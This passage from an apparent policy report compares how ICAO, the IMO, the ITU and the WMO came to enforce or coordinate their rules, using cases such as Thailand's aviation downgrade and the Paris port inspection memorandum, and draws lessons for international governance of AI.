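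The incentive to comply comes mostly from Article 33 of the Chicago Convention. Every aircraft on an international flight needs a certificate of airworthiness from the country that registered it, and its crew need licences. Other members must recognise these documents if the requirements for issuing them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. An airline that serves forty countries can therefore use one set of certificates, but if its home country lets the requirements slip, the other thirty-nine no longer have to accept them. Under Article 6, a scheduled airline also needs a country's permission to fly there, so a government that neglects the standards puts its own airlines' foreign routes at risk.

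The Convention also has its own penalties. If an airline defies a final decision in a dispute, every member must close its airspace to that airline, and the Assembly must suspend the vote of a state in default. But somebody has to bring a formal dispute first, which governments rarely want, and refusing permission to land is much simpler.

### From voluntary visits to compulsory audits

For its first half-century ICAO had no systematic way to check whether governments applied its standards. The United States started checking before ICAO did. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, then began to examine whether foreign authorities supervised their airlines as ICAO's standards required, according to an FAA order on the programme.

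ICAO followed in the mid-1990s with safety assessments that governments could request and that voluntary contributions paid for. They covered licensing, flight operations and airworthiness, and ICAO showed the results only to the country concerned. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* says that 67 assessments in two years confirmed a worldwide problem with safety oversight. Warwick reported that some 85 governments had asked for an assessment by 1998. About half the membership had not, presumably including some of the countries with the most serious failings.

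In November 1997 a conference in Montreal agreed to make the audits compulsory, though FlightGlobal reported doubts that ICAO would act against countries that ignored the standards. The Assembly approved the plan on 2 October 1998, starting on 1 January 1999. According to FlightGlobal, members also agreed that the audits should be used only for safety, because a government could otherwise cite a rival's poor result as an excuse to keep out competing airlines. ICAO paid for the programme from its regular budget and required every government to sign the same memorandum without changes.

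ICAO released the results more slowly. Before the 1998 vote, Learmount described a proposed right to publish them after six months if safety problems remained. In 1999 governments got a summary on a secure website that the public could not see. Full reports went to all members under a policy that ICAO dates to 2004. In March 2006 the aviation chiefs of 153 states agreed to put results on ICAO's public site, an initiative that the Council's president described in an aviation safety magazine (Kotaite, 2006, *No room for complacency*). From 2007 ICAO also identified "significant safety concerns", problems too urgent to wait for the usual repair plan. It disclosed unresolved ones first to governments and later to the public.

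ICAO audits governments rather than airlines. Its auditors work through a list of questions, which numbered 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. Among 159 states, the average rose from 62.47 per cent in 2014 to 68.67 per cent in 2024. ICAO puts the worldwide average for 2025 at 69 per cent. Anyone can look up a country's score on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page and compare it with the world average.

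ICAO's figures for the eight parts of a national oversight system show a large difference between having rules and enforcing them that is lost in the average.

| What auditors check | Average score, 2014 (%) | Average score, 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| Institutions and their functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
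| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Continuing inspection of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

Governments have improved most at training staff and setting up institutions, and least at getting known problems fixed. About 40 per cent still lack procedures for escalating penalties, such as fines or suspensions, when an airline does not correct a fault. In 2024, Europe and the North Atlantic averaged about 70 per cent on resolving safety problems, while western and central Africa averaged about 36 per cent.

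The audit programme is also small for a membership of 193. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audits and other activities in 2025, with seven postponements. The activities produced 2,862 findings, and ICAO closed 985. At 20 activities a year, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach every member once, so some published scores come from audits done long ago. Serkan Simitcioglu, who now runs the programme, wants ICAO to explore time limits for old results.

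### Losing access to markets

An audit score carries no penalty. The United States and the European Union supply the best-known ones, by denying airlines access to their markets.

The US system, which the FAA formally established in 1992, sorts countries into two groups. The procedure in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* usually begins with a week-long visit to the foreign regulator. Inspectors use a checklist based on ICAO's standards and organised under the same eight headings as ICAO's audits. A country that satisfies all eight is in Category 1, and a country that fails any of them is in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing US services but cannot expand them or start new ones. The restrictions also apply to codeshares, in which one airline sells seats on another's flight under its own flight number. The FAA's *International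 Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed Bangladesh and a group of eastern Caribbean states in Category 2 as of 18 April 2025.

The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban a single airline, and the policy in the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List* also allows it to ban every airline from a country whose authority cannot supervise them properly. The list had 154 airlines after the June 2026 update, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). There were 126 from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, 22 from Russia, which has its own conflict with ICAO, and six that the EU had banned individually. Passengers add some pressure. In a survey that accompanied the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would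 still book with a listed airline, but only 12 per cent check the list before they fly.

### Thailand, from audit to repair

Thailand is a good example because the losses came quickly and the repairs were documented. ICAO audited the country in January 2015. On 20 March it told other governments, though not yet the public, that it had found a significant safety concern, according to a South Korean official who spoke to The Jakarta Post (2015). In a clarification quoted in JURIST's *Thailand aviation safety measures fall below UN agency standard* (2015), ICAO said this label means that the state is not supervising its airlines and aircraft well enough, and does not necessarily point to a fault in any of them.

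Within a week Japan had blocked new flights from Thailand. By the end of March South Korea and China had also stopped Thai airlines from flying charters and opening new routes. Existing scheduled flights continued, but the Thai new year was approaching and budget airlines had sold many charter seats. Thailand's aviation chief said airlines had cancelled about 100 charter flights to Japan alone and refunded or changed some 30,000 tickets (Malay Mail, 2015). Japan then let six Thai airlines fly charters from 11 April to 31 May (AIN, 2015).

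Thailand then missed a 90-day deadline, and on 18 June ICAO put a public red flag beside its name. According to the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand, the auditors had made 572 findings, 33 of them significant safety concerns. The country's score was 34.20 per cent. Later that year the FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2. Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) attributes the downgrade to a shortage of technical officers and problems with certification for hazardous goods.

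One weakness was that a single government department both ran airports and regulated aviation. In October 2015 the government gave safety to a new regulator, left the airports with a separate department, and moved accident investigation to the transport ministry. The regulator rewrote the rules, hired and trained inspectors, and made every Thai airline with international flights requalify for its operating certificate. An ICAO team returned in September 2017, and ICAO removed the red flag on 6 October.

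At that point 463 of the 572 findings were still open and the score had risen only to 41.46 per cent. Thailand had dealt with its most urgent problems but was still far from full compliance. About a year and a half later its score reached 65.07 per cent, roughly the world average.

Thailand took far longer to recover its American rating. The Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025) describes a US reassessment that began in November 2024 and identified 36 more problems. The FAA restored Category 1 on 22 April 2025. The US test is stricter, which probably explains some of the delay. But Thailand also had little to lose from the US downgrade. Thai Airways had dropped its loss-making US flights shortly beforehand, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1*. A ban on new flights to Japan, South Korea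 and China, by contrast, hurt Thailand immediately.

A country can tolerate a penalty for many years. The EU banned all of Kyrgyzstan's airlines in 2006 and didn't lift the ban until June 2026. To get it lifted, the Kyrgyz authority suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven active, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). Exclusion from a market is a strong incentive for a government whose airlines earn money there, but a rather weak one otherwise.

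### Have audits and ratings made flying safer?

Part of the evidence that the audits work comes from repeat visits. ICAO compared the latest two audits of states it had audited more than once in the past decade. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. ICAO concludes that states tend to improve with every new audit. The average net gain was 4.94 points, but 44 per cent of the cases got worse. Some of the gain may also be statistical, because ICAO chooses which states to visit partly on the basis of poor earlier results, and an unusually bad score is likely to be followed by a better one even if the audit achieves nothing.

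Better audit scores matter only if fewer people die. ICAO's evidence on this is a before-and-after comparison. It applied the lowest fatal accident rate between 1975 and 1999 to the traffic of later years and found that far fewer accidents had happened than that rate implied. ICAO credits the audits along with other causes, including better technology. But the comparison has no control group, and it assumes that safety would have stopped improving in 1999 without the audits, which is hard to believe.

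*Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) estimates the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding at one in 350,000 in 1968–77, one in 1.3 million in 1988–97 and one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007. The risk was therefore already halving about once a decade before ICAO began its audits. It fell almost threefold, to one in 7.9 million, in 2008–17, the decade after audit results became public. The timing is consistent with the audit results having helped, but it fits newer aircraft and better pilot training equally well.

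Accident figures for single years don't help in judging a regulator, because they swing more than its work could explain. The rate rose from 1.87 accidents per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024, according to ICAO (2025), then fell to 2.2 in 2025. Fatal accidents dropped from ten to four between 2024 and 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people.

The US and European systems have even less published evidence behind them. The FAA cites "tangible improvements" in foreign oversight but gives no figures. The European Commission says countries under scrutiny tend to improve to keep their airlines off the list. Thailand's reforms support that claim, but Kyrgyzstan's twenty years on the list do not. There is decent evidence that outside pressure can make a government build a proper regulator. It is plausible that this pressure also affects the number of crashes,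 but these figures don't show whether it does.

### The IMO and the problem of slow amendments

Even after its founding treaty had come into force, the IMO could barely change its own rules. Its main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, covers areas such as hull construction, fire protection and lifeboats. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only when two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Members agreed on six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none came into force. Few governments opposed them, but most had not got round to submitting their acceptances, and the number required rose every time another country joined.

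The 1974 version of the Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS), in force since 1980, introduced tacit acceptance for technical amendments. Once members adopt an amendment, it takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage. In a treaty with 150 parties, an amendment once needed 100 governments to accept it, whereas now 51 must object to block it on numbers alone. A government that objects in time is not bound, but objecting takes effort and draws attention.

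Tacit acceptance helps only after members have agreed on a text. It has not helped the proposed carbon price for shipping, because members postponed their decision on it in October 2025.

### Flags and ports

Even after the IMO sped up its amendments, many governments had little interest in applying the rules. A ship comes under the law of the country that registers it, known as its flag state. Shipowners can choose almost any country, even landlocked Mongolia, and many countries earn fees by registering foreign ships. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage, though few of the owners live there. A registry that inspects strictly may lose customers to one that doesn't, so flag states have an incentive to be lax.

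European governments wanted stricter enforcement after the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany in March 1978 and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. In January 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, agreeing to inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. It is an agreement between authorities, not a treaty, and it took effect within six months. Similar agreements now cover most of the world's coasts, and the US Coast Guard runs its own inspection programme.

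In the Paris system, a shared database rates each ship's risk by its age, type, flag, operating company and record. High-risk ships face an inspection every five or six months, and low-risk ones every two or three years. The inspector checks the certificates and the ship's general condition, then looks more closely if something seems wrong. The owner gets a deadline to fix minor faults. If the ship is unsafe to sail, the port detains it until the owner has repaired it, which is expensive because the ship earns nothing in the meantime. The authorities publish the detention, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban from every port in the region. The IMO's treaties supply the standards and the legal authority to detain. They also bar ports from treating ships from countries outside a treaty more favourably than ships from countries in it, so an owner gains nothing by registering a ship in a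 country that never signed.

Ports in the Paris system detained ships after about 9.5 per cent of inspections in 2000 and about 3 per cent in the early 2010s. The rate has since risen to around 4 per cent. The earlier fall suggests that ships improved, but the rate does not measure how many ships are substandard. Since 2011 inspectors have concentrated more on risky ships, which raises the rate even if the fleet stays the same.

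Researchers have better data on port inspections than on aviation audits, because inspectors visit the same ships repeatedly. In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff (2008) analysed 4,080 records from the Swedish maritime authority for 1996 to 2001 and estimated that an inspection reduced the number of faults reported at the next one by 63 per cent. However, the study counted faults rather than accidents, and a ship with an unusually bad inspection will tend to do better next time anyway. Sabine Knapp and Philip Hans Franses (2007) addressed the first problem by matching more than 180,000 inspections with accident records. They found that inspections were associated with a lower risk of the most serious accidents, and that authorities could have chosen better which ships to inspect.

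The inspections also give owners of decent ships a reason to avoid flags with bad records, since those flags attract more inspections and delays. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre argued in *Flagging Standards* (2006) that this pressure had pulled the larger open registries up towards a middling standard. Liberia, whose flag was once known for lax standards, has spent many years on the Paris system's white list of good performers.

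### What the two systems have in common

Neither agency had working enforcement when it opened its doors, or for a long time afterwards.

| Milestone | Aviation (ICAO) | Shipping (IMO) |
|---|---|---|
| Governments sign the founding treaty | 1944 | 1948 |
| The treaty comes into force | 1947 | 1958 |
| Tacit acceptance applies to the main safety rules | 1947 | 1980 |
| National authorities begin organised checks on foreigners | 1992 | 1982 |
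| The agency's own audits of governments become compulsory | 1999 | 2016 |

ICAO had the better treaty, but shipping got organised national checks ten years sooner. Accidents probably explain the difference better than institutional design does, since the European port inspections and the American ratings each followed a disaster close to a rich country. Governments might similarly take a long time to enforce an AI agency's rules, even if the rules were excellent from the start, and then act in a hurry after something had gone badly wrong.

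Countries can enforce aviation and shipping rules by turning away violators, who then lose business. An airline cannot make money from a route to Tokyo if it cannot land there, and a shipowner needs ports that will unload the cargo. A ship can change its flag within days, so ports mostly punish the individual ship. But an airline's right to fly abroad usually depends on its nationality, which it cannot easily change, so the FAA can put pressure on a whole country through its airlines.

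The pressure fails when a company doesn't need the market. Several hundred ageing tankers now carry Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan oil to buyers who make few checks. These ships avoid strict ports, so port inspections have very little effect on them, and some fly the flags of countries that never registered them.

Enforcement also needs national authorities that can act. Japan and South Korea could block new Thai flights within days because they already had regulators with legal powers and staff. ICAO and the IMO did not have to create such regulators. International rules are poorly enforced where the national authority is weak, as the audit scores for resolving safety problems show.

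Finally, the rules require things that inspectors can see. Ronald Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) is the best study of why this matters. Tankers used to wash out their tanks at sea and pump the oily water overboard. One set of treaty rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, and another required new tankers to carry equipment that reduced the need to discharge any. Owners often broke the discharge limits but complied almost universally with the equipment rules, even though the equipment cost them more. Nobody could watch a captain discharging oil at sea at night, but port inspectors could check for the equipment, and shipbuilders and insurers would also notice if it was missing.

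An AI model is harder to inspect than a ship because it is a file that people can copy, and customers abroad can use it without anything passing through a port. Inspectors could still examine data centres, security and test records, and a government could bar a company from selling to its citizens. This would resemble an audit of a regulator and its airlines more than a ship inspection, which is partly why Trager and colleagues proposed certifying whole jurisdictions. The kind of rule Mitchell found to work would require equipment or procedures that somebody can verify before a model goes into service. A rule about what a model may do afterwards, on a private server, looks more like the discharge limits.

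### Do the agencies matter, or only the powerful states?

A sceptic could conclude that ICAO and the IMO matter little, because they only supply the text of the rules and rich countries do the enforcing. Much of the history supports this view. The United States was rating countries seven years before ICAO's compulsory audits began. In 1998, according to FlightGlobal, 35 European countries set up a shared database of unsafe foreign aircraft. FlightGlobal's report on the 1997 conference described ICAO as having "salvaged" a role as a safety watchdog. Members probably would not have agreed to compulsory audits if the United States had not already been conducting its own.

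ICAO's standards matter even when individual countries enforce them. The FAA judges foreign regulators against these standards, which their governments have accepted, rather than against American law. A poor country can therefore work towards one list of requirements instead of a different list for each rich country. A ban on foreign airlines would also be harder to defend as a safety measure, rather than as protection for domestic airlines, if the country imposing it had written the standard itself.

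In Thailand's case, ICAO did more than write the rules. Its team carried out an audit, and Japan and South Korea acted on it within days of a private warning from ICAO. Without the audit, each would have had to send its own inspectors to Bangkok, and might not have known that it should. The IMO was closer to the sceptic's picture of an agency that only writes rules. For more than thirty years after the Paris agreement, ports found the substandard ships, but the IMO could not require checks on the governments that had certified them.

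Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a volume on lessons for AI that includes a chapter on ICAO, proposes a similar division of labour, with domestic regulation as a layer between industry standards and international bodies. Microsoft would be one of the regulated companies, so its preference deserves some caution, but the proposal does match aviation and shipping, where national regulators do most of the enforcement.

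Regulators in other large markets can check even the strongest regulator, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia, and the two accidents killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft and at first maintained that it was safe. China grounded it on 11 March, the EU closed its airspace to it on 12 March, and the United States followed on 13 March. ICAO had no power to order any of this. China and the EU could stop relying on the American certificate because they had capable regulators of their own and Boeing needed their customers. If the United States or China broke an AI rule, enforcement would likewise require another market that the company involved could not do without.

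## Why do rival states cooperate on radio spectrum and weather data but not on the internet?

Aviation and shipping rules depend on countries being able to turn violators away. The ITU, which coordinates radio, and the WMO, which coordinates weather data, rarely need such enforcement, because a country that ignores their arrangements usually damages its own services. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in both agencies throughout the Cold War. The ITU has had much less success with the internet, even though its members and procedures are the same, so the difference must be mostly due to the subject.

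### Radio interference and the frequency register

Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same area drown each other out, and radio waves cross borders. The United States lost its coordinator in 1926, when a court ruled that the government had no power to assign frequencies to broadcasters. Within months, around 200 new stations opened, and existing ones changed frequency or increased their power. In some cities, listeners heard mostly whistles and overlapping voices. Congress created a licensing commission in February 1927.

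Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Suppose two neighbouring countries can each broadcast on channel 1 or channel 2, and channel 1 carries further. In the invented figures below, country A's benefit comes first and country B's second.

| | B uses channel 1 | B uses channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses channel 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| A uses channel 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Once country A is on channel 1 and country B is on channel 2, neither gains by moving, so nobody has to police the arrangement. But the two countries still need a way to reach it, and they will argue about who gets channel 1. The political scientist Stephen Krasner wrote in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that states could agree on the need to divide the spectrum, but power strongly influenced how they divided it.

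The ITU's members divide the spectrum through the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty whose first version dates from 1906. World conferences revise it every three or four years. The treaty allocates each band of frequencies to one or more uses, such as broadcasting, mobile phones or satellite navigation, and governments license their stations within these allocations. If a station might interfere with another country's, its government negotiates with that country and notifies the ITU. ITU staff check the technical details and enter the frequency in the Master International Frequency Register. Later users must avoid interfering with a station that has a valid entry.

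Satellite operators normally have seven years from their first filing to start using a frequency, so that governments cannot reserve frequencies indefinitely. Poorer countries objected in the 1970s that rich ones would still take the best orbital positions before anyone else could afford a satellite. Conferences in 1985 and 1988 therefore set aside at least one position for every member.

The Radio Regulations Board, a panel of 12 elected specialists, interprets the rules and can cancel entries in the ITU's frequency register. ITU (2026) lists a request to cancel the entry of a satellite network called KSU_CUBESAT among the business of the Board's first meeting that year. Cancellation is the closest thing the ITU has to a penalty, but it is meant for frequencies that an operator isn't using as registered, not for interference.

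Most states follow the ITU's radio rules because they want their own stations protected, and a government that tolerates interference with its neighbours can expect interference in return. A company is also unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a satellite without a secure frequency. Phones cost more in a country that chooses unusual bands. This explanation is convincing but hard to test, because nearly every state is a member. Members also kept some of the hardest cases out of the system. Article 48 of the ITU's constitution leaves them "entire freedom" over military radio, although they should follow the rules on interference as far as possible.

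### When a state wants to interfere

A government that wants to block a foreign signal has no reason to coordinate. The Soviet Union jammed Western radio stations for much of the time between 1948 and 1988, while its delegates continued to negotiate frequencies at ITU conferences. The ITU could not stop the jamming, which ended when Mikhail Gorbachev's government changed its policy.

In 2024 Ukraine, France, Sweden, the Netherlands and Luxembourg complained to the ITU that Russia was disrupting European satellites. They reported jammed GPS signals, danger to air traffic control and interrupted children's television, and identified the Russian enclave of Kaliningrad as one source, according to Advanced Television's *EU satellites disrupted by Russia* (2024). The ITU's Radio Regulations Board called the interference "extremely worrisome and unacceptable" and told Russia to stop any deliberate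 interference immediately, according to The Record's *UN urges Russia to ‘immediately’ cease interference in European satellites*.

ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 98th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025) refers to a "persistent and increasing number" of reported cases of interference with satellite navigation that March. In July the ITU brought Israel together with Jordan and Egypt, and the Board urged Israel to act (ITU, 2025). The ITU has since set up a public web page on such cases, but its *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* shows the Board still reminding governments of their obligations and urging them to prevent harmful transmissions.

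The United States has also faced a complaint. Iran objected that people there were using Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, without a licence from the Iranian government. The regulators asked the United States and Norway, which had filed Starlink's frequencies with the ITU, to take "immediate action", according to Space Intel Report. Starlink kept working in Iran. By January 2025 Space Intel Report was citing both this dispute and the Russian jamming as evidence of the limits of the ITU's power. Many people would sympathise with Iranians trying to get around censorship and not with Russian jamming, but the ITU could not enforce its request in either case.

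States that are not great powers can also resist. Italy's FM radio stations have interfered with those of its neighbours for many years, because Italy would have to take frequencies away from its own broadcasters to fix the problem. The ITU helped organise talks in Malta in May 2024 (ITU 2024) and in Switzerland in October 2025, but ITU (2025) found no improvement on FM after the second round.

In all these disputes the ITU could establish facts, hold meetings, publish its findings and tell a government to stop, but it had no power to fine a government or switch off a transmitter. Its rules are good at preventing accidental interference between states that both want clear signals, but they do little to stop a state that gains from interfering.

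### Why weather services share their data

Weather forecasters depend on other countries even more than broadcasters do. A forecast for Paris five days ahead needs measurements from the Atlantic and North America, where much of its weather comes from. Heads of national weather services founded an international organisation in 1873, and the WMO, established by treaty, replaced it in 1950.

The exchange of weather data can break down in an all-out war. During the Second World War, governments encrypted or withheld weather reports because a forecast could help the enemy plan a bombing raid. But the exchange survived the Cold War. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the WMO's members approved the World Weather Watch, which combined observing stations, communication links and forecasting centres. Its three world centres were in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne. Paul Edwards's history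 *A Vast Machine* (2010) describes how the programme made data exchange a permanent, routine part of forecasting.

Commercial disputes later caused more trouble for the weather data exchange than ideological ones. By the early 1990s several European weather services were selling data and forecasts, and they complained that private companies could get their data free through the exchange and then compete with them. The United States, which gives away its government's weather data, wanted the exchange to stay open. As a compromise, Resolution 40 of 1995 required members to share "essential" data free and without restrictions, but let them put conditions on the commercial re-export of "additional" data.

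A new policy replaced the earlier one in October 2021. Members "shall" exchange core data freely and "should" exchange recommended data, which may carry conditions. The policy also covers oceans, ice, rivers, air composition and space weather, which modern forecasting models all use. At the same meeting, members agreed on a minimum observation network, which generally requires hourly readings from surface stations no more than 200 kilometres apart and two balloon launches a day from stations no more than 500 kilometres apart.

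A state that withholds its weather observations makes its own forecasts worse. Only a few centres run the best global models, and most other countries rely on their results. If a country's readings don't reach those centres, the models start with poorer data on the weather over that country. The country could also lose foreign data if others retaliated. Satellites have probably reduced the damage one country can do by withholding readings, but forecasters still use balloons and ground stations to measure what satellites measure poorly.

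The WMO has no real penalty for missing data, and most gaps have more to do with cost than secrecy. Russia cut many of its weather balloon launches from two a day to one in 2015 to save money, and many poor countries cannot afford enough stations. *The Value of Surface-Based Meteorological Observation Data* (2021), a World Bank study by Daniel Kull and colleagues with the WMO and Britain's Met Office, estimated that meeting the requirements for a minimum observation network would bring benefits of over $5 billion a year worldwide. That is a projection by organisations that want the stations built, but it helps explain why a fund now pays poorer countries to collect and share readings.

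### How engineers came to run the internet

The internet needs coordination too. Two websites cannot use the same name, just as two stations cannot share a frequency. But engineers solved this problem before governments took much interest in it.

In the 1980s governments and telephone companies worked through the ITU and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on a set of networking standards called OSI. Researchers, many of them funded by the US government, were developing a rival set, TCP/IP, which was free and already worked. By the mid-1990s TCP/IP had won. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which began in 1986, still maintains it. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) describes the IETF as a body that anyone can join and that decides by consensus, producing standards that are voluntary and free to use. The Internet Society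 helps fund the IETF, so it isn't neutral, but the method has clearly worked on a huge scale.

In 1998, a non-profit corporation in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), took over the management of domain names. Other governments resented that it worked under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. Because ICANN already managed domain names, an ITU treaty could do little to make the internet work better. It could change who controlled the internet, but governments disagreed about who should.

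### The split in Dubai

The International Telecommunication Regulations, a separate treaty from the Radio Regulations, dated from 1988, when state monopolies ran most telephone networks. ITU members met in Dubai in December 2012 to update them. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted governments to have more authority over the internet, and objected that the United States had a special role through ICANN. Many developing countries had more practical concerns. They wanted help with spam, fraud and network security, and their telephone companies were losing income as calls moved online.

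The United States and most European governments opposed extending the treaty to the internet. They argued that clauses on security and spam could give governments an excuse to inspect and censor messages. They also objected to moving decisions into an organisation where only states vote, because engineers, companies and civil society groups would lose influence.

Russia and its partners withdrew a proposal that would have recognised each state's right to regulate its "national Internet segment". Negotiators included a statement in the final treaty that it does not address the content of telecommunications, and they put the main passage on the internet in a non-binding resolution supporting an equal role for all governments. Opponents were still not satisfied, and the decisive dispute was over a clause on every state's right of access to international telecommunications, which countries under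 sanctions favoured. The clause passed by 77 votes to 33, and the United States announced that it would not sign the treaty.

Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the treaty, 89 (62 per cent) did so at the conference, including Russia, China, Brazil and most African and Arab states. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and the whole European Union did not sign, so the majority could not bind the countries where most of the large internet companies were based.

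The new treaty came into force in 2015 for the states that accepted it, and others kept the 1988 version. Calls and internet traffic kept crossing between the two groups, which suggests that the treaty regulated little that operators needed. Expert groups have since reviewed the treaty but have not settled whether to renegotiate it.

The United States gave up its contract with ICANN in 2016, but handed oversight to a community of companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments rather than to the ITU. Fiona Alexander, who managed the handover for the US government, thinks it weakened the charge that Washington controlled the internet (Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*). She has an interest in saying so, but the contract had been one of the best arguments against US control.

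### Facial recognition and a new internet protocol

Companies can influence the ITU more easily through technical standards than through treaties. The ITU's *Connecting the world and beyond* counts over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations among the agency's members. They pay fees and can propose and help draft standards, though they have no vote at the ITU's main conference. The standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law or a buyer requires them.

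In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Common standards can help equipment from different manufacturers work together, but critics said these would favour the companies' own products and make intrusive surveillance look like a normal technical choice. They were particularly worried about poorer countries, which often adopt ITU standards because they have few experts to write their own. The concern is plausible, though there is little hard evidence on how much these standards affect what governments buy.

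In 2019 Huawei went further and, with other Chinese organisations, proposed that the ITU work on "New IP", a possible successor to the protocol that carries internet traffic. Huawei argued that holograms, remote surgery and similar services would need faster and more predictable connections than the existing design allowed. The IETF replied in 2020 that it saw no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet these needs, and warned that a parallel effort could harm interoperability. Western governments and civil society groups also feared that the design would help states monitor users or cut them off, which Huawei denied. The ITU's members did not agree to take up the proposal.

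### Doha, November 2026

The ITU held its main conference, which meets every four years, in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Members re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, as secretary-general with 164 of 173 votes, Pham reports in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. She had no opponent, so the vote shows that few governments objected to her but not how they would have chosen between rivals. Alexander reports that the United States and China both won seats on the ITU's Council and Radio Regulations Board, while Russia won a seat on neither, which she attributes to its invasion of Ukraine.

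The ITU has worked on AI since 2017, but its main conference did not adopt a resolution on the subject, Resolution 214, until 2022. The United States was among the countries that proposed it, but by 2026 wanted to cut it back. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion article by the telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski, describes the US proposal. It would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", deleted references to shared concerns, and barred ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. The new term came from President Trump, who had told the UN General Assembly in September that his government would use it, according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Rutkowski calls the five other proposals modest, including a joint one from China, India and Vietnam.

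Governments agreed in Doha to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", to support international standards and best practices, and to help developing countries build AI skills (Gibson, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, 2026). Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes this as an expansion of the ITU's AI work. The published priorities do not include regulation, ethics, tests of frontier AI or oversight of its developers. That is close to what the United States wanted, but it is unclear from the announcement whether members accepted the American ban or avoided the subject.

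The outcome of the internet disputes is also unclear. African countries had proposed changes to the review of the telecommunication treaty two days before the conference, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other proposals would have reopened negotiations or ended the review. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 members attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, but that the ITU's closing announcement did not explain how members had settled these questions. The ITU restricted the provisional text to authorised users. Alexander thinks open battles over internet governance are fading, and the lack of a public split in Doha supports her view, although governments may only have postponed the argument.

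### Are AI standards more like spectrum or the internet?

On this evidence, AI standards look more like internet governance than like spectrum or weather data. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts over 470 of the agency's AI standards and related publications, including drafts. Many concern telephone networks, video coding, smart cities and similar applications. They may be useful, but few deal with what a frontier model might do.

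Some AI standards do solve coordination problems. For example, AI agents from different companies need common ways to identify themselves and exchange messages, and the ITU set up a group on agents' identity in July 2026. But as with the internet, developers can set these standards without a treaty. Anthropic published a protocol for connecting models to outside tools in 2024, its competitors adopted it, and an industry foundation now looks after it. The ITU would have to offer something better than the standards already in use, which OSI and New IP failed to do.

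Standards for judging models are more political because they require choices about which dangers to test for and what counts as a pass. In March 2025 the ITU adopted F.748.44, which its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie other AI products. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-backed academy leads the work to turn the standard into a testing system. The United States is unlikely to accept a test developed under Chinese leadership as the measure of its companies' models, and China would probably be just as reluctant to accept an American one. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, told the Geneva summit that binding global frameworks for AI are essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

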